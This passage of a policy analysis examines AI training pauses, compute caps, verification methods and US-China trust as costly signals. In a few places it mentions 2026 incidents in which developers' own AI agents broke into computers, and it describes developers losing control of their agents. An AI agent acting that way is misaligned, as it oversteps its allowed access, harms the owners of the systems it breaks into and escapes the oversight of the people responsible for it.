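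Toner's standard makes sense for safety but weakens a pause as a signal. A company that pauses to fix a fault should finish as soon as it safely can and keep its chips and staff busy in the meantime. The better it does this, the less it gives up, and the more easily a company based in a greedy state can do the same. To reassure a rival government, the company would probably have to stay paused after fixing the fault, when its interests favoured restarting.

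Shorter stops may also become routine. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. By November the company had acknowledged that its new requirements slowed its releases. If every developer adopted such checks, a rival would have even less reason to treat a two-week stop as a concession.

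## Capping compute

Instead of pausing, a state could cap the size of a single training run, the number of AI chips in use, the construction of data centres (or the power supplied to them), or the production of new chips. These caps differ in how soon the state would lose something and how long it would need to recover the loss.

### Four kinds of cap

| What the state limits | What it costs | Exposure if the rival carries on | Breakout time |
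|---|---|---|---|
| The size of one training run | Its largest new models, though it can keep selling old ones and running experiments | Small at first, growing as the rival trains larger models | The length of the run it gave up, usually weeks or months |
| The chips in use | Sales and research as well as large runs | Larger, because research slows too | Days longer than above if the idle chips are intact, months or years longer if the state has destroyed them |
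| New data centres or their power | Little at first, then a growing share of planned capacity | Small in the first year, then large | One to several years |
| Chip production | Chipmakers' sales at once, AI capacity only later | Slow to appear and slow to repair | Months if the factories stand idle, years if the state has closed them or never built them |

The breakout times for construction and production are rough estimates. A state with empty buildings and spare power could replace a data centre much faster than a state that had to wait for a grid connection.

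A government can lift a limit on the size of training runs overnight, because it still has the chips, staff and power. Reversing a ban on new data centres takes longer because the government has to build them, and if it has destroyed chips, it must buy or make new ones. But caps that take longer to reverse aren't always better signals. A government loses little at first from a ban on new data centres if projects already under construction can open on schedule. A greedy government could announce a ban, benefit from its rival's trust for a year and lift the ban before losing much. Cancelling half-built sites would be more convincing, because the government would lose capacity it had been counting on.

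What a state sacrifices under a production cap depends on who makes the chips. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) note in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that the Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates around 90% of the most advanced logic chips used for AI, while the American company Nvidia designs most AI chips. The United States would therefore need Taiwan's cooperation to cap production, and a state that makes few chips would sacrifice little by promising not to make more.

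### Breakout with the chips in place

Nvidia's H100 chip performs about 10^15 operations a second. Suppose a state has 200,000 chips of this class and gets 40% of their theoretical speed during training. Together they perform

200,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 8 × 10^19 operations a second.

A run of 5 × 10^26 operations would then take 6.25 million seconds, or about 72 days. If the state has limited the size of its runs but kept its chips, its breakout time for a model of that size is roughly ten weeks, plus the time needed to take the chips off other work, assemble the data and test the software.

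The result is sensitive to the assumptions. Scher and colleagues assume 50% utilisation and lower-precision arithmetic that doubles the chips' speed, which they call realistic but optimistic. The run would then take 29 days. At the original speed and 40% utilisation, a million chips would need only about two weeks. At that speed and utilisation, destroying half of the 200,000 chips would lengthen the run to about 145 days, so even a drastic and irreversible cut would add only ten weeks to the breakout time.

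Keeping the chips protects a state with many of them better than a state with few. If the rival had 40,000 chips, the same run would take it 361 days. Even if it discovered a breach on the first day and started its own run that day, it would finish more than nine months after the state that broke the cap. The leading state could regard a limit on run size as protection that requires little sacrifice, while its rival would see that the leader could abandon the limit and still win.

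### How better algorithms erode a cap

A cap limits how much computation a state can use, but better training methods let the state do more with the same amount. Suppose algorithms become three times as efficient each year, so that a developer needs only a third as much computation to reach the same performance. A state that halves its compute budget makes up the loss once efficiency has doubled, which takes log 2 / log 3 = 0.63 years, or about 7.6 months. If algorithms became six times as efficient each year, it would take about 4.6 months.

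Estimates of the true rate vary widely. Carlsmith cites 2024 research by Ho and colleagues that found the computation needed for a given level of performance halved about every 8 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. That is an annual gain of 2.8 times, with a range of 1.8 to 5.3, so a sixfold annual gain would be above that range. The table shows how long a state would take to make up for compute cuts of different sizes.

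| Efficiency gain per year | After a 50% cut | After a 90% cut | After a 99% cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 times | 14 months | 3.9 years | 7.8 years |
| 2.8 times | 8 months | 2.2 years | 4.4 years |
| 5.3 times | 5 months | 1.4 years | 2.8 years |

Progress can also jump suddenly, which an average rate doesn't show. In the conference version of their paper, Scher and colleagues cite Ho and colleagues' estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. Past rates also may not hold under a cap. Carlsmith expects progress to slow if researchers have less compute for experiments, but points out that AI systems able to do research could speed it up.

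Better algorithms undermine a cap that is meant to prevent dangerous systems, because they eventually let a state build such systems within its limit. They do much less to reduce a capped state's disadvantage against its rival. Suppose two states have equal amounts of compute and one halves its own. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, the capped state can build after 7.6 months whatever it could have built before the cap. But a rival with the same algorithms still has twice as much compute for as long as the cap lasts. A greedy state wants to be ahead, so it would still sacrifice something it values by accepting the cap.

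This assumes that both states have the same algorithms. A state that limits only its largest runs can use the rest of its chips to look for better methods and keep them secret. It might then regain or even improve its position while appearing to hold back. A cap on total chips makes this harder because it also restricts experiments.

### The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft agreement

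Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose leaders argue that superintelligent AI built with anything like today's methods would cause human extinction. Their draft treaty would have the United States and China lead a coalition that halts progress towards such systems, possibly for decades. It would strictly limit the size of training runs, control where chips are located, and allow for limits on chip production.

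The draft bans new training runs above 10^24 operations and further training of existing models above 10^23. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 need approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors and may use only approved techniques. Smaller runs need no permission. The 10^24 limit is below the 3 × 10^24 operations used to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that Scher and colleagues describe as near the state of the art in August 2025. The run in the ten-week example uses 500 times as many operations as the limit allows.

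The rules for chips are looser. Each country would have 120 days to place every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s in a declared and monitored facility. Owners could keep their chips and go on using them to run existing models, but they would have to switch off any group of chips if monitors could not tell what it was being used for. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. They would take about a week to perform 10^22 operations and two years to perform 10^24, so someone with a small undeclared cluster could not easily carry out a banned run.

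Factories could keep making chips under supervision. The treaty's governing council, whose only initial members are the United States and China, could limit annual production to the amount needed to replace old chips and allow modest growth. The limit is explicitly meant to keep a country from stockpiling chips that would shorten its breakout time.

The provisions differ greatly in how easily a state could reverse them.

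| Provision | How quickly a state could undo it |
|---|---|
| Ban on runs above 10^24 operations | With 100,000 H100s, a run would pass the limit in under three hours |
| Keeping chips in monitored facilities | Days, if the government expelled the inspectors and kept the chips |
| Limits on chip production | Years, if it had to build new factories |
| Ban on research into better algorithms | Researchers could restart quickly but could not recover the lost time |
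| Showing training code and data to inspectors | Never, since the inspectors can't unlearn what they have seen |
| Giving up chips and chipmaking equipment on withdrawal | Years, and perhaps a decade or more |

The last row applies to a country that leaves by the rules, which require it to give 12 months' notice and, during that time, to hand over or disable its large clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. A country that broke the treaty would keep them unless other members sabotaged, seized or bombed them, all of which the draft permits as a last resort. A greedy government would be reluctant to sign if it expected the others to use force, but if it thought they would not risk a war, it might sign and plan to cheat.

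Scher and colleagues acknowledge that leaving the chips in place may make breakout too quick for other countries to intervene. They estimate a country might need a decade or more to build the necessary infrastructure if the coalition dismantled existing chips and the industry that makes them. They chose the more permissive version to preserve the benefits of existing AI and make the treaty easier to accept. They rely on monitoring and enforcement to make up for the shorter breakout time.

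Scher and colleagues would also restrict research because better algorithms would weaken a fixed compute cap. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, the limit of 10^24 operations would have to fall to about 10^23 after two years to keep capabilities constant. The largest cluster that a person could own without monitoring would shrink from 16 H100s to one in about two and a half years. After that, the coalition would have to start monitoring ordinary computers, which Scher and colleagues consider morally undesirable and perhaps impossible. They would rather restrict the work of a few thousand or tens of thousands of specialists.

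A government worried about exploitation would not accept the whole draft as a first step. The draft is the large decision that a smaller step is supposed to prepare for, and Scher and colleagues say the political will for it does not yet exist. They suggest reaching it in stages, beginning with joint declarations and limited exchanges of information. The dialogue on AI that the American and Chinese governments agreed to in September 2026 resembles those early stages. According to War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026), the dialogue would not restrain either country's AI development and includes no means of verification or enforcement.

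### Whether a cap hands over the lead

If only one state caps its compute, its rival may overtake it. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent argued in November 2026 that American labs had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

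A cap gives up a lead more slowly than a complete stop, because the capped state can still improve its algorithms. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that the compute used to train leading models was growing four- to fivefold a year. If compute grows fourfold a year and algorithms improve threefold, the combined gain is twelvefold a year, and a six-month lead amounts to a factor of about 3.5. If the United States had that lead and froze its compute at the present level, while China's kept growing fourfold a year and both countries' algorithms improved equally fast, China would need about 11 months to catch up. It would need six if the United States stopped altogether. Halving American compute and then letting it grow as before would shorten the lead by just over three months.

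China might not be able to expand that quickly. Bessent said it was "probably many years behind" in making its own chips, though he was defending his government's policy. On 16 November the Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including those Chinese customers rent abroad. If China could only double its compute each year, it would take nearly two years to close a six-month American lead. A temporary American freeze would then be much less dangerous than critics of unilateral restraint fear. The danger would grow if China found another source of chips or greatly improved its algorithms.

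A shared compute freeze would have to last longer than a complete pause to test a rival, because at these growth rates it stops only about 56% of progress. The rest comes from better algorithms and would continue. For rivals at 10% trust, with stakes growing in proportion to time, the earlier estimate was a complete pause of 2.4 to 3 months. A freeze would need to last about 4.3 to 5.4 months to put as much at stake.

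A mutual cap would leave each side less exposed, but the two countries would have to agree on what to cap. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place. If the United States had five times as many chips as China, it would still have five times as many after both countries halved their stocks. An equal limit on the size of training runs, like MIRI's, would let both countries train models of the same size. China might accept that more readily, but the United States would lose much of the value of its larger stock.

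Scher and colleagues list the loss of the American technological lead among the drawbacks of their proposal. The United States would keep some of that lead at first, because it could still run the larger models it had trained before the treaty. Its bigger stock of chips would also let it run more copies of these models and break out of the treaty faster.

By accepting an equal cap on compute, the United States, as the leader, could reveal a good deal about its aims, but it would learn little about China's from China's agreement. A greedy American government would have a strong reason to refuse, because it would be giving up its best chance of dominating China. A greedy Chinese government would lose less by accepting, since the cap would mainly hold back its stronger rival.

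### How long restraint on compute could last

Carlsmith distinguishes two ways one country or company can hold back alone. It can "burn a lead", using the time it is ahead to work on safety without falling behind, or it can drop out of the race and accept that others will overtake it. A cap that a state keeps only while it leads is an example of burning a lead, so it lasts no longer than the lead does. Other countries have to hold back too if the state is to gain more time than that.

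He is fairly optimistic about doing this by limiting compute. Frontier AI needs large numbers of specialised chips, conspicuous data centres and equipment that only a few companies can make. He guesses that a large coalition could be reasonably confident that nobody would build and deploy AI capable of ending the world "at least for a few years", and perhaps for much longer. To achieve this, it could tighten its limits as algorithms improved. He seriously doubts that the restraint could last for decades, but thinks the first few years would be the most valuable for safety research.

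Algorithmic progress is one of his main reasons for doubt. If the leading developers stopped completely and a rogue project with 10% of their compute improved its algorithms at the historical rate, it would catch up in a little over two years. A project with 1% would need about four and a half years. How long a cap stays effective therefore depends on how much compute escapes it and on the rate of algorithmic progress, which nobody knows precisely.

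Carlsmith and MIRI disagree about whether governments could extend this period by restricting research. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, and think governments could keep track of many of the most important researchers through interviews, intelligence work and protection for whistleblowers. Carlsmith thinks a government could enforce such restrictions reasonably well at home. He is much less confident that it could check for secret, state-backed research in a rival country, and fears that the surveillance needed to be sure would itself be dangerous. The small number of experts supports MIRI's view that governments could restrict research by private groups, but it is less help in detecting a government that hides its own researchers, because a secret project might need only a small fraction of those experts.

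A cap is also hard to lift safely. Before allowing a more powerful model, an international body would want evidence that the model was safe, and the developer might have to reveal its methods to provide that evidence. Carlsmith expects the United States to assume that anything it showed to a body with Chinese staff would reach the Chinese government. Any secret project that obtained those methods would need less compute, so the remaining limits would not hold for as long.

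He also worries that a hidden race in algorithms would destabilise a cap on chips. If each government believes the other is doing secret research, it has a reason to do the same, even if both would prefer that neither did. A greedy government might even welcome the cap, obeying the limits on chips while continuing its research in secret. If its algorithms became three times as efficient each year, after two years it would get nine times as much out of its chips as a rival that had honoured a ban on research. At the slowest rate in Ho and colleagues' range, it would still get more than three times as much.

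## What the rival can see and which motive it infers

A government could leave its largest data centre idle for three months and still fail to reassure its rival. The rival might doubt that the machines were idle, or believe that the government had stopped them for reasons unrelated to goodwill. Unlike the states in Kydd's model, real governments would have to work out from incomplete evidence what their rival had done, and then guess why.

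### How poor observation weakens a signal

Kydd's model leaves out a greedy state's option to announce a pause and secretly carry on. Suppose a benign state would really pause 80% of the time, while a greedy state would really pause 10% of the time and fake a pause 60% of the time. The table shows how far an apparent pause would raise a rival's trust from 20%.

| Share of fake pauses the rival detects | Trust after an apparent pause |
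|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Half | 33% |
| 90% | 56% |
| All | 67% |

A benign rival holds back only if its trust is above 50%, which would require it to detect more than five in six fake pauses. This assumes that the rival never mistakes a real pause for a fake, and that greedy states fake pauses equally often however good the monitoring is. In practice, better monitoring would discourage some of them from faking.

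### What each method can show

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide verification into two tasks for the inspecting state: checking that the declared uses of AI chips are what their owner claims, and checking that there are no undeclared uses in known or hidden data centres. They describe six methods that could eventually provide largely independent evidence. The table applies these methods to a pause or a cap.

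| Method | What it could reveal | Readiness in July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| National intelligence | A secret run or site | Already in use and possible without the other state's consent, but of unclear effectiveness |
| Whistleblower programmes | A breach that staff know about | Close to ready, but dependent on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Staff interviews | Accounts that contradict each other | Has precedents, but dependent on how well people lie |
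| Security features inside AI chips | The work a chip has done | Some versions are common, but a determined state could probably get round them |
| Devices that intercept data passing between chips | Work that differs from what the owner declared | Still research, and the strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Sensors that measure power use and similar quantities | Activity that the declared work doesn't explain | Still research |

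Baker and colleagues treat satellite images and public information as less robust supplements. These are probably most useful for checking a ban on new data centres, since a large building site with new power lines is hard to hide. They are much less useful for checking a pause. Suppose a developer has 100,000 chips that draw 1.4 kilowatts each, including cooling, or 140 megawatts in total. If it left them all idle, the site's power use would fall sharply. It would lose less money by stopping its largest run and moving 95% of the chips to other projects, but power use would then fall by at most 7 megawatts, which a rival could mistake for ordinary variation.

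An inspector inside the data centre would need to know what the chips were computing, and the methods for establishing this still need research. The developer would also want to hide its models and code from the inspector. Baker and colleagues think states could eventually verify compliance without exposing such secrets, and they found a plausible way to address every problem they identified. But they warn that states could probably evade the chip-based and sensor-based methods until researchers make substantial progress.

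Baker and colleagues' conclusions also apply only to large operations, meaning thousands of chips running for several months. Two thousand H100 chips running for two months, which is near the bottom of that range, would perform about 4 × 10^24 operations. That is four times the limit in MIRI's draft treaty, so a cap that strict would require closer monitoring than they examine.

Most of these methods also need the consent of the state under inspection. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) assumes that governments have the political will to cooperate against major risks. Two governments at 10% trust may lack that will. A rival watching a unilateral pause would then have to rely mainly on its own intelligence services and whatever the pausing state chose to show.

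### Why a secret project is so hard to rule out

A state can let inspectors confirm that a data centre is idle, but it cannot directly show them that it has no others. Baker and colleagues list hidden data centres, and large collections of chips scattered across many sites, as a separate problem from checking known facilities. The rival can only search for them, and become more confident that none exist each time it finds nothing.

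Suppose the rival thinks there is a 30% chance of a secret project and runs a search that would find one 60% of the time. If the search finds nothing, the chance falls to 15%. A second, independent search that also found nothing would reduce it to 6%, but one with the same blind spots as the first would leave it at 15%. Six independent methods that each caught half of all breaches would together miss only one breach in 64. Real methods are less independent, because a government that picked its most loyal staff for a secret project would weaken both whistleblower programmes and interviews.

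A larger secret project is also more likely to be reported. If 200 people knew about it and each had a 1% chance of reporting it, there would be an 87% chance that at least one did. With 20 people, the chance would be 18%.

Chip records would let inspectors compare the number of chips made or imported with the number in declared facilities. But even good records could leave a dangerous gap. If a country had 2 million H100-class chips and inspectors could account for 98% of them, 40,000 would be missing, enough to complete the run of 5 × 10^26 operations described earlier in about a year. If the country had only 100,000 chips, the same 2% gap would be 2,000 chips and would matter much less.

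*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) recommends exercises in which one team tries to evade the monitoring and another tries to detect the evasion. Such exercises would give governments evidence for the detection rates that the calculations here assume. Until that evidence exists, a cautious rival may well treat a failure to find a secret project as only weak evidence that there is none.

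### Several reasons to stop a training run

Even if the rival is sure that a pause is real, it still has to decide why the pause happened. The pausing state may want to reassure the rival, or the developer may be afraid of its own system or have legal or commercial problems. The developer may also be running short of money or chips, in which case the rival could take the pause as a sign of weakness and speed up.

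These other explanations make a pause less informative because they apply to greedy states too. Suppose a benign state would pause out of goodwill 40% of the time, and a greedy state would pause to look benign 5% of the time. Suppose also that both types have the same chance of pausing for some unrelated reason.

| Chance of an unrelated reason | Benign states that pause | Greedy states that pause | Rise in trust from 20% |
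|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40% | 5% | To 67% |
| 10% | 46% | 15% | To 44% |
| 30% | 58% | 34% | To 30% |
| 60% | 76% | 62% | To 23% |

A 10% chance that a state has an unrelated reason to pause is enough to keep the rival's trust below 50%. Both benign and greedy states pause more often in the lower rows of the table, but the ratio of benign to greedy pause rates falls from 8 to 1.2.

The timing of a pause therefore affects how a rival interprets it. The American pauses of 2026 followed break-ins by the companies' own agents, so a Chinese official could explain them without assuming that Washington meant to reassure Beijing. No Chinese official appears to have said publicly what the pauses revealed about American aims. A pause that began when nothing had gone wrong would be harder to explain away, though a suspicious rival might wonder what the developer was hiding.

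### When fear of one's own system is persuasive

A pause caused by fear is weak evidence of how a state regards its rival, but it may still persuade the rival that the technology is dangerous. The rival could then prefer mutual restraint for selfish reasons, as in Carlsmith's example.

In the first table of payoffs, a greedy state gets 2 from exploiting a rival's restraint and 1 from mutual restraint. Suppose the state thinks competing carries some risk of a disaster that would reduce its payoff by 5. If the risk is 10%, exploiting the rival's restraint is worth 1.5, so the state still prefers it to mutual restraint. If the risk is above 20%, exploitation is worth less than 1, so the state prefers mutual restraint.

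A pause could cause such a change. Suppose the rival sees a 10% chance that the whole technology is dangerous, and thinks a developer would pause 70% of the time if its system were that dangerous and 20% of the time if it were safe. On seeing a pause, the rival should raise its estimate of the danger to 28%, though its trust in the developer might barely change.

The effect would probably be smaller than this. A developer that warns about its own model is also advertising how powerful the model is. Stopping work is better evidence than a warning because it costs money, but the rival might conclude that the developer had been careless and trust its own engineers to do better.

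The kind of danger also matters. A greedy government could take OpenAI's worry about Astra's hacking abilities as evidence that such a model would be worth having, but evidence that a developer has lost control of its agents should worry every government that hopes to use them. The 2026 incidents provided both kinds of evidence, so it isn't obvious whether they made restraint or racing more attractive to a government that wanted an advantage.

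Chinese officials at least say they take these risks seriously. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China's AI development* (2026), the head of China's Ministry of State Security called for faster work on a system to prevent and manage AI security risks. In November, Xi Jinping told Donald Trump that their countries should work together to keep AI under human control, according to the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, cited in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Such statements are easy to make, but they suggest that an American developer's warning would not be the first Chinese leaders had heard.

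### How prior attitudes alter the reading

So far, every observer in these calculations has applied Bayes' rule correctly. Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun (2019), in *The Price of Peace*, tested whether people interpret costly signals this way, using two survey experiments on members of the American public about the 2015 agreement that limited Iran's nuclear programme. People who needed the least reassurance were the most likely to change their beliefs in response to costly signals, so the signals pushed opinions further apart. Kertzer and colleagues attribute this to motivated scepticism, the tendency to accept evidence that fits one's existing beliefs and look for faults in evidence that doesn't.

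One signal can widen a disagreement even without such bias. Suppose a dove is 60% confident that a state is benign, a hawk is 10% confident, and both see it take a step that benign states are four times as likely to take as other states. The dove's confidence should rise to 86% and the hawk's to 31%, so the gap grows from 50 points to 55. But further signals of the same strength should bring them together, and after three the dove would be at 99% and the hawk at 88%. If the hawk instead thought benign states were only 1.2 times as likely to take each step, he would still be at 16% after three. A state making concessions therefore risks that its most important audience will learn the least from them.

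Bias can also make people quicker to infer hostility than conciliation. In a survey experiment on Americans, *Quick on the Draw* found that mobilising a small proportion of an army convinced people that another state was hostile, but removing even a large proportion did not convince them that it was conciliatory. Some of this asymmetry may be reasonable, because hostile states often have a motive to look friendly, while friendly states seldom have a motive to look hostile. But states also mobilise out of fear, and rivals who ignore that possibility make the security dilemma worse. If officials react the same way, one new restriction on chip exports could outweigh several weeks of paused training.

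Takei (2025), in *International Reputation Costs and Assurances*, examined whether states lose credibility abroad when they break a commitment to peace, which would give them a reason to keep it. The 2024 preprint describes a preregistered survey experiment in the United States about hypothetical military build-ups by China and Japan. The results indicated that breaking a peaceful commitment damaged credibility. To use this effect, a state would have to say publicly what it was promising and for how long. The companies that paused in 2026 promised foreign governments nothing, so they had little reputation at stake and broke no commitment when they resumed.

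All three studies used Americans as the audience, whereas an American pause would have to persuade Chinese leaders. Officials also have intelligence reports, expert staff and more time than survey respondents, which may make them less prone to these errors. They may instead be even harder to persuade because they have held their views for so long.

### Agreeing about the rival and still disagreeing about the response

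Kydd found that Gorbachev's costly steps succeeded after less costly ones had failed. According to Walsh's summary of the evidence in *Do States Play Signaling Games?* (2007), Soviet proposals in 1985 to stop nuclear testing and missile deployments hardly changed American beliefs. The withdrawal from Afghanistan, unilateral cuts in conventional forces and acceptance of the revolutions in eastern Europe did change them. A short AI pause looks more like the 1985 proposals than like the later steps.

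Kydd treats the United States as one actor, but Walsh points to several people and institutions, called veto players, that could block an American response even after beliefs change. Evidence can gradually settle their disagreements if they hold different beliefs about the rival, but further proof of the rival's good intentions does not help if they want different things.

To test this, Walsh compares two American responses to the same Soviet actions. On European security, the George H. W. Bush administration and congressional Democrats agreed about Soviet aims and American goals. The United States moved quickly to reassure Moscow that a united Germany inside NATO would not threaten it. At a July 1990 summit, NATO agreed to scrap its nuclear artillery and replace its doctrine of forward defence.

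Most officials again thought that the Soviet Union and its former satellites deserved generous economic aid, but Bush gave priority to controlling the budget deficit. In 1990 and 1991 the United States provided 7.7% of the aid that foreign governments and institutions committed to eastern Europe, compared with 74.2% from the European Community and its members. Bush and his national security adviser later called their programme for Poland "embarrassingly meager". Bush also rejected French and German proposals to consider a Soviet request for $15–20 billion.

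The comparison is useful because the Soviet signals were the same in both cases. It doesn't isolate preferences completely, since American officials also doubted that Gorbachev was serious about economic reform and thought aid to the Soviet Union might be wasted. Poland and Hungary are better evidence for Walsh's argument, because both had begun real reforms and still received little.

A Chinese leadership convinced of American goodwill could respond in the same way. It might welcome a pause and offer a small concession, such as more talks, while continuing to train its own models because it wanted economic growth and independence from American suppliers. An American observer could easily mistake that response for proof of greedy aims. The observer could not use the report's definition of a benign state to determine China's motive, since a government may value AI for reasons unrelated to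 its rival.

### Who speaks for the state

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for a global slowdown in AI development. NDTV Profit's *China Differs On Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call* reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman and Elon Musk backed him. The next day, Trump played down calls for his government to slow AI development and said that "whoever wins AI, wins". A few days earlier, three American agencies had accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to extract capabilities from American models. China's Commerce Ministry denied the accusation.

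Amodei's essay also contained a mixed message, since he wrote that global pacing would require cooperation with China but wanted the United States to keep its lead and continue restricting China's access to advanced chips. An editorial in the state-run *Global Times* called the essay a "Cold War playbook" for AI. Asked about the essay, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global governance of AI. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute told the Associated Press that the obvious question from Beijing's perspective was what cooperation on safety would look like if the United States was also restricting China's access to computing power.

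A benign American could sincerely hold Amodei's position. If he thought a Chinese lead would be dangerous, he would want to slow down without falling behind. But a greedy American would also like a slowdown that preserved the American lead, so Beijing cannot tell from the proposal which of the two it is dealing with. Yoder made the same point about arms control agreements whose terms favour the state proposing them.

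Trump's remark might even cancel the effect of a company's pause. Suppose a pause is 1.5 times as likely under a benign government as under a greedy one, and that leaders of greedy states make such remarks 80% of the time and leaders of benign states 40%. If the two pieces of evidence are independent, the pause and the remark together would lower trust from 20% to 16%. If benign leaders made such remarks 60% of the time, perhaps to please voters, trust would rise to 22%. A rival therefore has to judge how much of a leader's rhetoric is meant for a domestic audience. It would probably give more weight to what the government did, and in this period the American government tightened chip controls but did not order or extend any of the pauses.

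Relations between China and Japan provide a recent parallel outside AI. In November 2025, Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, said that a Chinese attack on Taiwan could threaten Japan's survival. According to a commentary from RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, she combined hawkish rhetoric with conciliatory gestures and lost credibility in Beijing, even though both messages came from a single leader. When companies send one message and a president sends the other, the rival may reasonably treat only the president's as evidence about the state.

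### The American–Chinese dialogue on AI

When Xi visited Washington in September 2026, the two governments set up a way to explain their actions to each other directly. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) announced that they had agreed to a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round in November, and to a communication channel for AI-related incidents. The White House named the talks the Super Intelligence Dialogue, after Trump's preferred term. China's foreign ministry said that it "respects the US side's wording", as Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports, but continued to refer to artificial intelligence.

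Chinese officials were much warmer about the dialogue than they had been about Amodei's essay. In Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*, the same foreign ministry spokesman describes the dialogue as grounded in respect, fairness and reciprocity. Taking part required no restraint, so this warmth is weak evidence of how China would respond to a request for restraint.

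The incident channel could still help a rival judge motive. If an AI agent from one country broke into computers in the other, a prompt warning might stop the victim from mistaking an accident for an attack. A government could also use the channel to report that a developer had stopped a run, and why. The other side would have little reason to believe the report unless it could check it, but an explanation given at the time, with technical details, would be harder to invent than one offered months later.

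In September, the governments did not announce when the channel would start, which incidents it would cover or what information they would share, according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026). In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo points out that each government would first need rules requiring its own companies to report serious incidents, and that the two would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other. Chris McGuire, a former official of the US National Security Council, thought that the summit's limited results might already be close to the most the relationship would allow, but that talks could still help build confidence.

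In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, but no written statement from the talks mentioned this agreement, as VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes. During the same visit, Trump said the United States opposed "anything to control or stifle" superintelligence.

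On the day of the Shenzhen meeting, Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA* reported that the two governments still had to settle the details of the incident channel. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* described a friendly meeting amid new American restrictions on AI chips, and reported that the two leaders were expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December. By late November, there seem to have been no public reports that the planned round of the dialogue had taken place or that the channel was working.

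## Designs that cost a greedy state more than a benign one

Suppose two governments are considering a six-month cap on the compute they use to train AI. A benign state would gain 10 if both kept to it. If its rival cheated in secret, the state would lose 2 a month for the three months it took to detect the breach and respond, or 6 in total. With 40% trust that the rival will comply, its expected gain is 0.4 × 10 = 4 and its expected loss is 0.6 × 6 = 3.6, so the cap is only just worth accepting. The minimum trust it needs is the possible loss divided by the sum of the loss and the gain, which is 6/16, or 37.5%.

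A greedy state first loses 3 by moving its chips into declared sites and admitting inspectors, then gains 8 from a secret training run while its rival holds back. Cheating leaves it 5 better off than refusing to join, so it joins, and its rival learns nothing from that decision. A useful design has to turn that gain of 5 into a loss without using up the benign state's margin of 0.4.

### Reversal only after a breach

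A state can accept a cap that it may leave whenever it likes, or one that it may leave only after inspectors confirm a breach by its rival. Either rule protects a benign state against exploitation. A greedy state loses more under the second, because it wants to leave when doing so would benefit it most, perhaps just after its engineers have found a better training method.

The stricter rule also makes a departure easier to interpret. A rival has little reason to think worse of a state that resumes after a confirmed breach, but strong reason to if there was no breach. If benign states would resume without a breach 2% of the time and greedy states 30%, a rival that saw this happen would go from 50% confident that the state is benign to 6%.

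But confirming a breach takes time. If the benign state has to keep to the cap during a one-month inquiry, its possible loss rises from 6 to 8 and its expected loss to 4.8. That is more than the 4 it expects to gain, so it would refuse the cap. A month spent restarting its own training would have the same effect.

A treaty could instead let the accuser resume at once and have inspectors rule on the accusation afterwards. That protects the victim of a breach, but a greedy state could invent a breach to get a head start. At the rates in the example, a month's head start is worth about 2.7, so the penalty for a false accusation would have to exceed that.

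A benign state may also have good reasons to resume that are unrelated to its rival, such as a third country racing ahead. It might refuse to sign a treaty that made no exceptions for them, but each exception would give a greedy state another excuse to resume. Since no authority can physically stop a state from leaving, the rule works only if leaving without cause makes a state much worse off.

### Steps worth taking whatever the rival does

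A state needs to fear exploitation only if its payoff from a step depends on what its rival does. McManus and her coauthors measure this with a number from 0 to 1 that they call independence. At 0, the payoff depends on the rival as much as it does in Kydd's model. At 1, it doesn't depend on the rival at all. Arms cuts usually score low, while reforms of welfare or land use score high, which explains the preference Penn State reports for domestic policies.

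If mutual cooperation is worth 1, exploitation costs a benign state *k*, and exploiting its rival would bring it *h*, then it will take the first step at any level of trust, however low, once independence exceeds

*k* / (1 + *k* − *h*).

With the article's illustrative values of 0.9 for *k* and −0.1 for *h*, the threshold is 0.45. When trust is above that level, no step is too large for a benign state to risk, so the Goldilocks problem disappears. Very high trust is still a problem, because a greedy state then has the most to gain from pretending to be benign.

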